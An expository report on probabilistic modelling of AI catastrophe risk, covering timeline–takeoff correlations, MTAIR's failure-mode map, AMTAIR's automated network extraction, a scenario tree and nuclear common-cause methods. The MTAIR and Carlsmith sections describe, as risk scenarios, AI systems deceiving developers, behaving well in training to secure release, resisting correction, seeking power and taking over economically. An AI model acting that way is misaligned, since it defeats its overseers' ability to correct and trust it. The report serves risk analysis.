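Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with training requirements centred on 10³⁶ calculations, then repeated them with a distribution centred on about 10³¹, since some people think 10³⁶ is too high.

| | Requirements centred on 10³⁶ | Requirements centred on 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| Full automation, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
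| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Lowering the requirement makes AGI arrive almost ten years earlier and shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. The report's summary calls the relationship between AGI's difficulty and takeoff speed strong, but it gives no correlation coefficient between the arrival date and the length of takeoff.

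The two sets of runs can give a rough estimate of part of the link between timelines and takeoff speed if they are treated as equally likely states of a parent node. Here, arrival is early if it comes before 2033.7, and takeoff is fast if it lasts less than 1.7 years. With the lower requirement, each has a 50% chance. With the higher one, interpolating between the published percentiles gives about 23% for early arrival and 30% for fast takeoff. If arrival time and takeoff speed are independent within each state, the chance of a fast takeoff is 40% overall and 44% given early arrival.

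That is a small increase for a change of five orders of magnitude in the parent. The full link is probably stronger, because the calculation leaves out all the variation within each set of runs, where training requirements still differ widely. Only a count of the individual runs would settle it. Someone could do that count, since *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, coded the model, ran the simulations and put an adjustable version online.

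Davidson also assumed that the inputs are correlated. He set a strong correlation between spending growth in different areas of AI, such as software and hardware research. He set a medium correlation between training requirements and the gap, and another between training requirements and spending growth, because spending can grow faster from a lower base. He suspects he set these correlations too high, which would make very fast and very slow takeoffs too common. The link between timelines and takeoff speed therefore comes partly from the model's equations and partly from his judgement.

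The blog Astral Codex Ten counts sixteen main parameters and about fifty additional ones, and raises the concern that forecasters adjust such numbers until the arrival date matches current opinion. It describes the takeoff figure as less suspect, since there was no settled opinion for it to match. But the same parameters determine both results, so a modeller who raises the training requirement because 2030 looks too early also slows takeoff, perhaps without meaning to.

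### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts from a measurable trend instead of guesses about the compute needed for AGI. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimates the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. The model extends this trend to Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. It then estimates the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin by which the best humans exceed the median professional. This period is closer to the usual meaning of takeoff than Davidson's.

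The model combines coding ability with research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Software efficiency, S, measures how much effective compute developers get from each unit of physical compute. Its growth rate is

growth rate of S = S^(−β) × research effort,

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Research effort is the quality of research taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments. Suppose that AI has taken over research and that coding ability and physical compute stay fixed. If research taste improves in proportion to S^m, the growth rate varies as S^(m−β). When m is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. When m is smaller, progress slows unless developers add compute.

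Several parameters affect both the arrival of the Automated Coder and the speed of what follows:

- **Ideas getting harder to find (β).** A higher β slows software progress while people still do most of the research, and again once AI does it.
- **Growth in compute.** More compute supports larger training runs and more experiments at every stage. When the forecasters lowered their estimates of growth in compute and in the number of human researchers, their date for full coding automation moved back by about a year.
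- **Dependence on experiments.** If companies can't run experiments fast enough, automated coding adds less to research, both when AI does part of the coding and when it does all of it.

The parameters with the largest effects are different, however. The time from Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. The arrival date depends heavily on whether each doubling of task length takes less effective compute than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this parameter alone, one of 33, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, found that assuming every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034, with his other inputs unchanged.

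The forecasters specified correlations between the parameters for coding improvement and those for research taste improvement, so some of the model's link between short timelines and fast takeoff comes from correlations they chose.

They report the link by comparing b across runs, where b is the length of each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed as a fraction of the previous doubling. At b = 0.7, the median value in their earlier model, each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer. Only 17% of all runs have a b below 0.7, compared with 35% of runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The superhuman coder is a more demanding milestone, equivalent to a company having 30 copies of each of its coders, with every copy as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times as fast.

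By Bayes' rule, runs with b below 0.7 reach this milestone in 2027 about 2.6 times as often as the other runs. AI Futures Project gives no correlation coefficient in its account of the model, and the phi coefficient for these two events also depends on the share of runs that reach the milestone that year. If that share is between 5% and 10%, phi is between 0.11 and 0.16. A reader might dismiss a correlation that small, even though very steep progress is twice as likely among runs that reach the milestone in 2027 as among all runs.

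### Disagreement about the direction

Kokotajlo doubts that short timelines go with fast takeoff. He suggests that if AGI arrives late, the world will have built up vast amounts of compute by then. The first methods to reach AGI will probably also use compute inefficiently, which leaves room for rapid improvement. A late takeoff could therefore be extremely fast, though he said he wanted to think about the question more.

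Some of Davidson's results support this idea for the period after AGI. With his best-guess training requirement, the world would have enough compute to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time somebody trains the first one. If the requirement were very low, below 10²⁸ calculations, there might be too little compute to run enough AGIs to speed up research much. So an AGI that is easy to build could arrive soon after AI can do 20% of tasks and still take longer to improve into superintelligence. The sign of the correlation may depend on which period the modeller counts as takeoff.

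No one has observed a takeoff, so no one has data to settle how timelines and takeoff speed are related. Both simulations show a link under a set of assumptions, parts of which remain uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't favour independence, because a modeller who gives them no common parent and no connecting arrow assumes that all the effects that link the two cancel exactly.

### What the missing link costs

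An invented network shows how that assumption affects the estimate. Timelines are short or long with equal probability, and takeoff is fast with probability 40%. Developers deploy misaligned systems with probability 80% if timelines are short and 40% if they are long. The failure goes uncorrected with probability 70% if takeoff is fast and 20% if it is slow. Catastrophe requires both a misaligned deployment and a failure to correct it.

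| Chance of a fast takeoff | Overall risk | Risk if timelines are short | Risk if timelines are long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% whatever the timelines | 24% | 32% | 16% |
| 60% if timelines are short, 20% if long | 26% | 40% | 12% |
| 20% if timelines are short, 60% if long | 22% | 24% | 20% |

The overall risk moves by only two points either way. The change equals the covariance between the drivers (0.1 or −0.1) multiplied by how far each driver shifts its own premise: 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02. For any table of risks with two such parents, the change is the covariance multiplied by

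(risk if short and fast) − (risk if short and slow) − (risk if long and fast) + (risk if long and slow).

Ignoring the link between the two drivers does not change the estimate of overall risk if their effects add. If each driver makes the other more dangerous, a positive link raises the risk.

Phi is about 0.41 in the example, well above the 0.11 to 0.16 estimated for the AI Futures runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. At those lower values, the overall risk would rise by less than one percentage point. The link affects the other columns much more. A forecaster who becomes convinced that timelines are short should put the risk at 40% if the link is positive and at 24% if it is negative. A network with independent parents gives 32% in either case, because it doesn't treat news about timelines as evidence about takeoff.

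The simplest fix is an arrow from timelines to takeoff speed, which adds one number to the takeoff node's table. But if governments paused AI development for ten years, AGI would arrive later without becoming any harder to build. A network with that arrow would use its figure for long timelines, which gives a lower chance of a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo's reasoning suggests that the pause could instead make a fast takeoff more likely, since companies might keep building up compute in the meantime.

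The alternative is to give both nodes a parent representing a shared input, such as the difficulty of building AGI. A pause would then change the arrival date but not the difficulty, while an unexpectedly early AGI would still be evidence that it was easy to build. A single parent can't reproduce the whole pattern, because the gap in Davidson's model makes takeoff faster and arrival later. A modeller who thinks both effects matter needs one parent for the difficulty and another for the gap, and has to estimate probabilities for every combination of their values.

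### The 2026 forecasts

The timelines node also needs its own probabilities, and forecasters give dates for different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) describes the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount. The project's August update made the forecasts slightly earlier again. It added methods based on AI revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, and the forecasters said these methods made them somewhat more confident.

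METR's simpler, eight-parameter model puts 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics with much later median dates of 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of every human occupation. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. Answers also shifted greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability.

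| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 |
| AI academics, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 (median) |
| AI academics, 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 (median) |

The difference in milestones explains only part of the gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and the academics'. AI that replaces a company's coders could still be worse than good lawyers or accountants at their work, so the 2047 milestone should come later than the Automated Coder. But Kokotajlo's median for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence is about 1.5 years, and superintelligence would exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. On his view, the cognitive part of the academics' milestone would probably arrive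 around 2030, about seventeen years before their median, though physical tasks could take longer. The academics also answered before the past three years of AI progress.

A parent node needs a probability for each of its states, so a median is not enough. In December 2025, Lifland's timelines ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th, with a median of mid-2032. This implies a more than 10% chance that his milestone comes after 2050. Kokotajlo put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at about 6%. The two forecasters built the same model but disagree about how much probability to give a state for very long timelines.

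A modeller who takes arrival dates from the 2023 survey shouldn't combine them with an unadjusted takeoff speed from the AI Futures Model. The model's takeoff figures average over runs in which the Automated Coder mostly arrives much sooner than the survey's dates suggest, and in that model late arrival tends to go with slow takeoff. The modeller could instead reweight the runs to match the survey's arrival dates and then use the resulting takeoff speeds. AI Futures Project did a version of this when it selected the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The reweighted speeds would still depend on the correlations the forecasters chose, including the one Kokotajlo doubts.

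## Three maps of the debate

Simulations of takeoff end once AI reaches a given level of ability, so they don't show which premises of a risk argument a fast takeoff would affect. Three projects go further by mapping many disputed questions at once. Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) drew arrows from takeoff to several routes to catastrophe, but its team gave few numbers. AMTAIR, the subject of a master's thesis, uses language models to turn an author's text into a Bayesian network with probability tables. Participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a tree of scenarios in 2026 and let users supply the probabilities.

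### MTAIR's modules

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the hypotheses that divide researchers on AI risk. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) presents a project that set out to extend this diagram by mapping hypotheses and cruxes, the points a disagreement depends on. The team also wanted to convert the map into software that could use probability estimates.

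The map concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks people do, or quickly learn to. It consists of modules, each with its own nodes and arrows. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), goes through them in this order:

1. General beliefs about intelligence, such as whether improvements get harder near the human level.
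2. The technologies that could lead to HLMI.
3. Takeoff, including whether AI improves itself explosively.
4. Learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own.
5. Safety research and its effect on the earlier questions.
6. Failure modes, the routes to catastrophe.

An arrow in the map means that information about one node changes the estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, if HLMI arrives soon, only a few breakthroughs can have remained, so each probably solved a large share of the problem and the last is more likely to bring a sudden jump in ability. The map therefore links short timelines to an abrupt takeoff, a link similar to the one Kokotajlo doubts. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* acknowledges that the arrow may feel backwards. The arrow works for forecasting but, like an arrow from timelines to takeoff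 speed, would mislead anyone who used it to study a pause in AI development.

### Takeoff in the map

The takeoff modules cover four questions. Does AI's ability to improve AI lead to explosive growth in its capabilities? Is there a sudden jump around HLMI that doesn't come from self-improvement? How fast does the economy grow afterwards? Are the most capable systems spread among many projects or held by a few? The team filled in the answers it attributed to three well-known writers and a generic sceptic.

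| | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Paul Christiano | Robin Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive self-improvement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Capability spread among many projects | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

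Among the four, a sudden jump and concentrated capability appear only in Yudkowsky's account. This fits the map's arrow from the jump to concentration.

The four answers also share causes further up the graph, such as the difficulty of improving intelligence once AI is near the human level. If improvement is hard, more breakthroughs probably remain before HLMI, the first HLMI is less likely to far exceed human ability, growth afterwards is slower, and leading projects gain less from buying more hardware. A model with takeoff speed and concentration as separate parentless nodes would leave out this shared cause.

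Evidence about such a node is hard to get. The team treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity, but admits that they can diverge. In its example, more computing power raises a future language model's accuracy on a test from 99% to 99.9%. That gain might be exactly on trend, yet the more accurate model could run companies while the other could do little more than write news articles. Tests on today's models may therefore provide little evidence about whether a sudden jump is coming.

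### From takeoff to a failure scenario

Takeoff reappears in several places in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*. The paper uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a project's ability to neutralise any opposition.

| Node that takeoff feeds | Effect of a faster or more abrupt takeoff |
|---|---|
| Correct course as we go | People have less time to notice and fix misbehaving systems |
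| HLMI is distributed | Other projects find it harder to catch up, and a sudden jump leaves one project ahead |
| Decisive advantage by economic takeover | The leading project outgrows the rest of the world sooner |
| Chance of a single HLMI achieving decisive advantage | Higher, because the gap between the leader and the others widens |
| Society becomes dependent on AI | More likely, so people can't simply switch the systems off |

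The economic-takeover node has the most explicit mechanism. It compares the time the leading project would need to produce more than half of the world's output with the project's lead over its rivals. As an invented example, suppose the project starts with 1% of the world economy and the rest barely grows. It needs about 6.6 doublings to reach half. If its output doubles every month, that takes less than seven months and a one-year lead is enough, but if it doubles every year, that takes more than six years and the same lead is far too short. The team treats this as a cautious estimate because a project could also gain power by manipulating people or seizing resources.

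The scenario that the team calls Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI requires the leading project to be misaligned and to achieve a decisive advantage. Takeoff speed is a shared parent of these two conditions, because a fast takeoff contributes to both. A fast takeoff gives developers less time to correct the systems, so any they didn't align in advance stay misaligned. It also lets the leader pull away from its rivals and from the governments and laws that might restrain it. Of the ways to avoid misalignment, only research that makes the first systems aligned from the start is largely unaffected by takeoff speed.

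Other nodes also affect both halves of the map. A system that resists correction is harder to fix and may also be more willing to eliminate competitors. A system that behaves well in training only to secure its release is harder to catch and more likely to seek influence, and seeking influence is one reason a project would pursue a decisive advantage.

In the map's second group of scenarios, Loss of Control, nobody gains a decisive advantage. AI systems may pursue imperfect proxies for what people want until civilisation can't recover, or many influence-seeking systems may collectively take power. Both scenarios require misaligned systems and probably a society that depends on them. In another scenario, which requires neither misalignment nor dependence, competition among people armed with aligned AI destroys most of what they value.

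In the scenarios with misaligned systems, a fast takeoff makes misalignment and dependence more likely but makes the third condition, the lack of a decisive advantage, less likely. The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume that fast and slow takeoff are equally likely and that the three conditions are independent given takeoff speed, and they leave out each scenario's other requirements.

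| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Average | Product of the marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems are misaligned | 60% | 30% | 45% | |
| One project gains decisive advantage | 50% | 10% | 30% | |
| Society depends on AI | 80% | 60% | 70% | |
| Misaligned project with decisive advantage | 30% | 3% | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Misaligned systems, no decisive advantage, dependence | 24% | 16.2% | 20.1% | 22.1% |
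| Either route | 54% | 19.2% | 36.6% | 35.6% |

Sharing the takeoff node raises the risk from the first route by about a fifth and lowers the risk from the second by about a tenth, so the total changes by only one percentage point. The node still matters because the risk is almost three times as high under a fast takeoff as under a slow one, and because policies aimed at a single dominant project differ from policies aimed at gradual loss of control. A modeller who looked only at the total might drop the node as unimportant.

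### How much MTAIR quantified

The published posts give no probability for any of these scenarios. The team provisionally defines "few" remaining breakthroughs as up to two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs, and "a huge number" as more than ten paradigms and a hundred breakthroughs. The model assigns each type of HLMI a fixed likelihood that AI with slightly too little hardware would fall far short of HLMI, and the team says this node needs more detail. The team planned to use a range of values for the rate of economic growth after HLMI. It says the logic of the Loss of Control module is more binary than is justified. That module leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds where only some systems are misaligned.

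The team planned to get the numbers from experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that the team didn't begin by asking for them because experts disagree about what terms such as "mesa-optimizer" (a trained system that itself pursues an objective) mean, so their probabilities might be answers to different questions. The team instead adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. A participant sorts cards with AI safety terms into groups and explains the arrangement while an interviewer asks questions. The team had tried this only among its own members.

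One of its examples shows how an interview can reveal a missing parent node. An expert asked how fast hardware will improve might answer that it depends on whether AI has sped up economic growth by then. The expert has given two conditional estimates and named a parent node, which the interviewer can add to the map instead of asking for a single average.

For fields whose structure is settled, the team describes a simpler procedure. Experts put a distribution on each node, the modeller may average these distributions node by node, and a simulation produces the forecast. The team doubts that this is enough for AI. Averaging node by node would also repeat the problem with Aida and Bjorn, whose total risk changed when their answers were averaged separately at each stage.

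MTAIR later produced a model with numbers, an Analytica version of Carlsmith's six premises that *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes. Unlike the project's earlier map, the model includes probabilities, but it omits the map's shared drivers, such as takeoff speed and timelines.

### From text to network

Valentin Meyer's University of Bayreuth thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR, a program that uses language models such as GPT-4 and Claude to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network. Meyer wants to remove the labour that kept maps like MTAIR's from being quantified. The chapter *AMTAIR* describes the program's two stages.

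In the first stage, the language model lists the variables in the text and the influences between them in ArgDown, a notation for argument maps. The main effect is at the top, and each cause is indented beneath its effect and marked with a plus sign. In the second stage, the program generates a question for each entry in the probability tables. A true-or-false node with three true-or-false parents needs eight questions, one for each combination of parent states. The language model takes the answers from the text where the author gives numbers and otherwise estimates them from words such as "likely". The result is in BayesDown, which is ArgDown with probabilities beside each claim.

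Here is the two-premise example from earlier in a simplified form of BayesDown:

```
[Catastrophe]: Misaligned deployment that nobody corrects.
  + [Deployment]: Developers deploy misaligned systems. {"p(true|hard)": 0.8, "p(true|easy)": 0.2}
    + [Alignment]: How hard alignment is. {"p(hard)": 0.5}
  + [Uncorrected]: The failure goes uncorrected. {"p(true|hard)": 0.7, "p(true|easy)": 0.1}
    + [Alignment]
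```

The name "Alignment" appears twice, and the program treats both mentions as one node with arrows to both premises. Adding a shared parent therefore takes one extra line, provided that the language model identifies it and uses the same name both times.

Separating the stages lets a person check the arrows before anyone argues about numbers. Meyer relies on this in *Discussion* when he answers the objection that automated extraction will miss subtle conditional relationships. He grants that the objection has merit and points to human review of the structure and repeated refinement.

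### Tests of the extraction

To see how closely people agree on this task, Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to extract a network by hand from the same text, working independently. The text was a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes. The two people agreed almost perfectly on the core risk factors and the arrows between them, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Meyer notes that a phrase such as "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably mean anything from 40% to 70%.

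The test was small, with two readers and one paper, and it measured agreement between people, not the program's accuracy. Meyer reports that AMTAIR's networks agreed well with the manual ones on the main causal relationships and that its probabilities fell within the range of the readers' interpretations, but he gives no score. His thesis mentions 70–80% structural accuracy as the level at which he thinks the tool would become useful, not as a measured result. He describes the validation as preliminary.

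The 30-point disagreement matters more for shared parents than for single premises. Suppose one reader gives a premise a probability of 70% when a driver is present and 40% when it is absent, while the other gives it 40% in both cases. Both have drawn an arrow from the driver to the premise, but in the second reader's model the driver has no effect, so the correlation the arrow was meant to represent is lost. Two readers can therefore agree on nearly every arrow and still disagree completely about how much the premises depend on their shared causes.

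Meyer's method for filling in missing numbers has a similar effect. When a text leaves a table incomplete, the program fills it by the principle of maximum entropy, which adds as little information as possible. If the author doesn't say how a driver affects a premise, the program assumes that the driver has no effect. Meyer calls such estimates conservative. When a common cause raises or lowers the premises' probabilities together, these estimates understate the chance that all the premises hold.

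### Carlsmith's argument as 23 nodes

Meyer's main demonstration uses Carlsmith's argument, whose six premises opened this report. The language model turned Carlsmith's text into 23 nodes joined by 29 arrows, with up to six levels between root causes and catastrophe. If catastrophe is the only node with no arrow leaving it, the network has between one and seven shared parents, meaning nodes with arrows to two or more others. Each of the other 22 nodes needs at least one outgoing arrow, and the remaining seven arrows must start from nodes that already have one.

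Meyer singles out one shared node, misaligned power-seeking, which has several parents and several children. Carlsmith names it because it is the subject of his argument. His text only implies the causes that make later premises likelier once earlier ones have come true, such as a technical problem that proved harder than expected or unusually fierce competition. The language model has instructions to look for common causes of several effects but not to impose an outside framework on the author, so it is unclear whether it should include these implied causes.

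The extraction did capture some implied dependence. Carlsmith observes that developers are unlikely to deploy systems that visibly fail, and in the extracted table, the chance of deployment depends on incentives and on whether AI systems deceive their developers.

| | Systems deceive | Systems don't deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build | 90% | 75% |
| Weak incentives to build | 60% | 30% |

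Deception raises the chance of deployment in both rows, as Carlsmith's observation suggests it should. At the other end of the network, human disempowerment has a single parent, the scale of power-seeking, and follows from it with certainty. Anything that makes humanity less able to recover, such as a history of ignored warnings, can affect disempowerment only through that node.

Carlsmith gives six main probabilities, but the program generated more than 100 questions, so the language model supplied most of the numbers in the network. It also used his figures without the conditions he attached to them. BayesDown records an overall probability for each node beside its conditional probability table, and the two can conflict. In Carlsmith's network, human disempowerment has an overall probability of 20.8% and leads to catastrophe with probability 95%. Catastrophe should then have a probability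 of about 20%, but the listed figure is 5%. The 20.8% is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, whereas his figure for disempowerment is 5.4%.

The thesis's textbook example contains a similar slip. Rain falls 20% of the time, and the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it doesn't, so it runs 32.2% of the time overall. Meyer swaps this figure with the one for wet grass, listing 44.8% for the sprinkler and 32.2% for wet grass. Neither slip would affect a calculation that uses only the tables, but the program prints the overall probabilities on the diagram, where a reader would assume they were correct. Meyer says the notation would allow a future system to detect and resolve such conflicts.

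He also uses the network to evaluate mandatory safety certification. In the network, certification lowers the chance that developers deploy a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%. The 70% is not one of Carlsmith's six probabilities. Risk falls roughly in proportion to deployment, so a premise chain with a separate deployment step would give the same answer. A shared parent would matter if the same cause affected both deployment and certification. Fierce competition, for instance, might make developers more eager to deploy and regulators weaker, so certification would achieve least in the worlds where it was most needed.

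### The 2026 scenario tree

Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, introduces an online tree of the ways AI could lead to existential catastrophe. Users enter their own probabilities, test how sensitive their total is to each one, and compare their worldview with other people's. The tree divides the future as follows:

- AI doesn't make existential catastrophe more likely.
- AI makes it more likely, and the danger comes mainly from several systems.
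- AI makes it more likely, and the danger comes mainly from one dominant system, which
  - has no internal model of existential catastrophe,
  - has such a model but doesn't expect its own actions to change the risk, or
  - has such a model and does expect this.

At each level, the options exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 100%. Each scenario has a probability and a chance of catastrophe if it occurs. The total is

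P(catastrophe) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe given the scenario).

This is the law of total probability, and it holds for any set of scenarios as long as exactly one of them happens. A network with a parent node does the same sum. For the three premises with a strong driver, in a tree that branches on alignment first, the branch where alignment is hard contributes 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 and the branch where it is easy contributes 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.004, which add up to the network's 0.26. Within each branch, the driver's state is fixed, so the tree needs no further adjustment for the correlation the driver causes.

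A tree is easier to explain than a network and can be calculated in a spreadsheet. But it grows quickly as drivers are added, because it must repeat each premise under every combination of their states, even for drivers that don't affect that premise. The table counts the probabilities needed for six premises, each affected by only one driver. The network column assumes that the drivers are independent.

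| Number of two-state drivers | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 27 | 14 |
| 3 | 55 | 15 |

If the drivers are linked, the network needs one more number with two drivers and up to four more with three. The saving also disappears if every driver affects every premise. Otherwise, the tree's extra entries are copies. With three drivers, a premise that depends only on takeoff speed appears eight times but has only two distinct values. To change one of those values, a user has to edit four copies, and missing one makes the premise depend on the other drivers by mistake.

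### Where the tree keeps its drivers

The 2026 tree avoids most of this repetition because it doesn't branch on timelines, takeoff speed or alignment difficulty. Its split between one dominant system and several is close to MTAIR's question of whether HLMI is distributed, which lies downstream of takeoff. A commenter on Herrington's post said that takeoff speed, the leading laboratories' attitude to safety and their leaders' altruism deserve consideration but are less important. In the tree, such factors affect the answer only through the probabilities a user enters.

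Another version of the project's tree included some of these conditions. *Are we locked into p doom*, by one of the participants, describes a tree that started from "Dangerous AI occurs" and had a detailed branch for what models can do. A thinner branch for the external environment contained favourable human policy and continued capacity to develop AI. The participant thought both could reasonably count as already certain, which would make assigning them probabilities almost meaningless. If they were certain, they would also create no correlation as shared drivers.

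### Are the branches independent?

The group describes the tree's nodes as both independent and mutually exclusive, but they can't be both in the ordinary sense of independence. If the danger comes from one dominant system with probability 40% and from several with probability 60%, independence would require both to be true 24% of the time, which the tree's definitions make impossible. The group acknowledges the dependence when it notes that raising one branch's probability lowers the others'. This doesn't make the total wrong, because the formula for the total accounts for it.

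The chances of catastrophe in different branches can also depend on each other, and here the claim of independence is a bigger problem. Suppose, in another invented example, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that its difficulty doesn't affect which scenario occurs.

| Scenario | Risk if alignment is hard | Risk if alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several systems (60%) | 35% | 5% | 20% |
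| One dominant system (40%) | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall | 49% | 7% | 28% |

A user who enters 20% for several systems and 40% for one dominant system gets the correct total of 28%. The sensitivity test is less reliable because it changes one figure at a time. Raising only the figure for one dominant system to 70% brings the total to 40%, and raising only the figure for several systems to 35% brings it to 37%. But a user who becomes convinced that alignment is hard would raise both figures, which brings the total to 49%.

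A shared cause also widens the spread of the total. If the user drew the two risks independently from their hard and easy values, the total would have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, compared with 21 points with a shared cause. The mean is 28% in both cases because the tree adds its branches, whereas in a premise chain the shared cause would change the mean too.

The mean of the tree does change if the driver also affects which scenario occurs. This could happen if uncorrectable systems eliminate their competitors, a possibility MTAIR raises. Suppose the probability that the danger comes from one dominant system is 50% if alignment is hard and 30% if it is easy, which still averages 40%. The overall risk becomes 29.5%. The tree gives that answer only if the user reasons that alignment is more likely to be hard in a world with one dominant system, and so enters 47.5% instead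 of 40% for that branch and 17.5% instead of 20% for the other. Carlsmith's chain also requires forecasters to reason from an imagined event back to its cause.

If the tree branched first on alignment difficulty, users would enter separate risks for worlds where alignment is hard and worlds where it is easy. A user who changed their mind about how hard alignment is would then need to change only one number, but the tree would have ten scenarios instead of five.

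## How nuclear safety analysts model shared causes

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents were modelling shared causes decades before anyone modelled AI catastrophe. They both name shared causes and use coefficients to cover them. They estimate the coefficients from records of equipment failures, but no comparable records exist for the premises of an argument about AI. A coefficient for those premises has to come from asking people how strongly the premises depend on one another, and experiments show that the answers vary with how the question is asked.

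### Two pumps and a beta factor

A nuclear plant has spare safety equipment so that one failure doesn't cause an accident. Suppose it has two identical cooling pumps, either of which can do the whole job, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail on the same demand once in a million demands. But the pumps probably came from the same factory, and the same crew maintains them. A design flaw or a wrongly fitted part can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

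The simplest coefficient for such failures is the beta factor, the share of a pump's failures that affect both pumps. If each pump fails on 0.001 of demands and the beta factor is 0.1, a common cause disables both on 0.1 × 0.001 of demands, or one in 10,000. Separate failures of the two pumps coincide on fewer than one in a million demands. A double failure is therefore about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the pumps failed independently, even though nine in ten pump failures affect only one pump.

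A third pump barely helps in this model, because the beta factor treats every common cause as disabling all the pumps. If the pumps failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a billion, but with the beta factor it stays at about one in 10,000.

The alpha factor model is less crude because it gives separate fractions for events that disable one, two or three pumps. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, call it one of the most widely adopted models of common-cause failure and describe it as based on an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures. In an invented example, the records for groups of three pumps contain 95 events that disabled one pump, three that disabled two and two that disabled all three. That makes 107 pump failures, of which 12 were shared. A beta factor of 12/107 would put the chance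 of losing all three pumps at about 1.1 in 10,000. The alpha factor model halves that figure, because only six of the 12 shared failures came from events that disabled all three.

### Named causes and the remainder

Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance, analysts model known shared causes explicitly. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would disable a system. If two pumps run on the same power supply, the tree shows the loss of that supply as a single event that stops both. For earthquakes, analysts estimate how often shaking of a given strength occurs and how likely each piece of equipment is to fail at that strength. The earthquake is then a shared parent node, and the failure probabilities at each strength make up the conditional probability table for each piece of equipment.

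The coefficient covers the causes that nobody has listed. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) explains that these causes are too varied to model one by one but together have a substantial effect on the system.

A coefficient alone wouldn't be enough, because it only links components of the same kind. The guidance has analysts group equipment that is likely to fail together, usually because it shares a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance regime or environment. A power failure also stops valves and instruments in other groups, which a coefficient for the pumps doesn't represent. A coefficient estimated from many plants' records also doesn't change when one plant gives each pump its own power supply. In a fault tree, engineers can model that change and see the calculated risk fall.

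An analyst who uses both methods can count the same failures twice. In the two-pump example, shared causes disable both pumps ten times in 100,000 demands. Suppose three of those ten double failures are caused by loss of the shared power supply. An analyst who adds the supply to the fault tree but leaves the beta factor at 0.1 gets 3 + 10 = 13 double failures per 100,000 demands. Removing the power losses from the pump records before estimating the beta factor corrects this. Each pump then fails 97 times in 100,000 demands for other reasons, and seven of those failures are shared, so the beta factor falls to 7/97, or about 0.07, and the total returns to 3 + 7 = 10.

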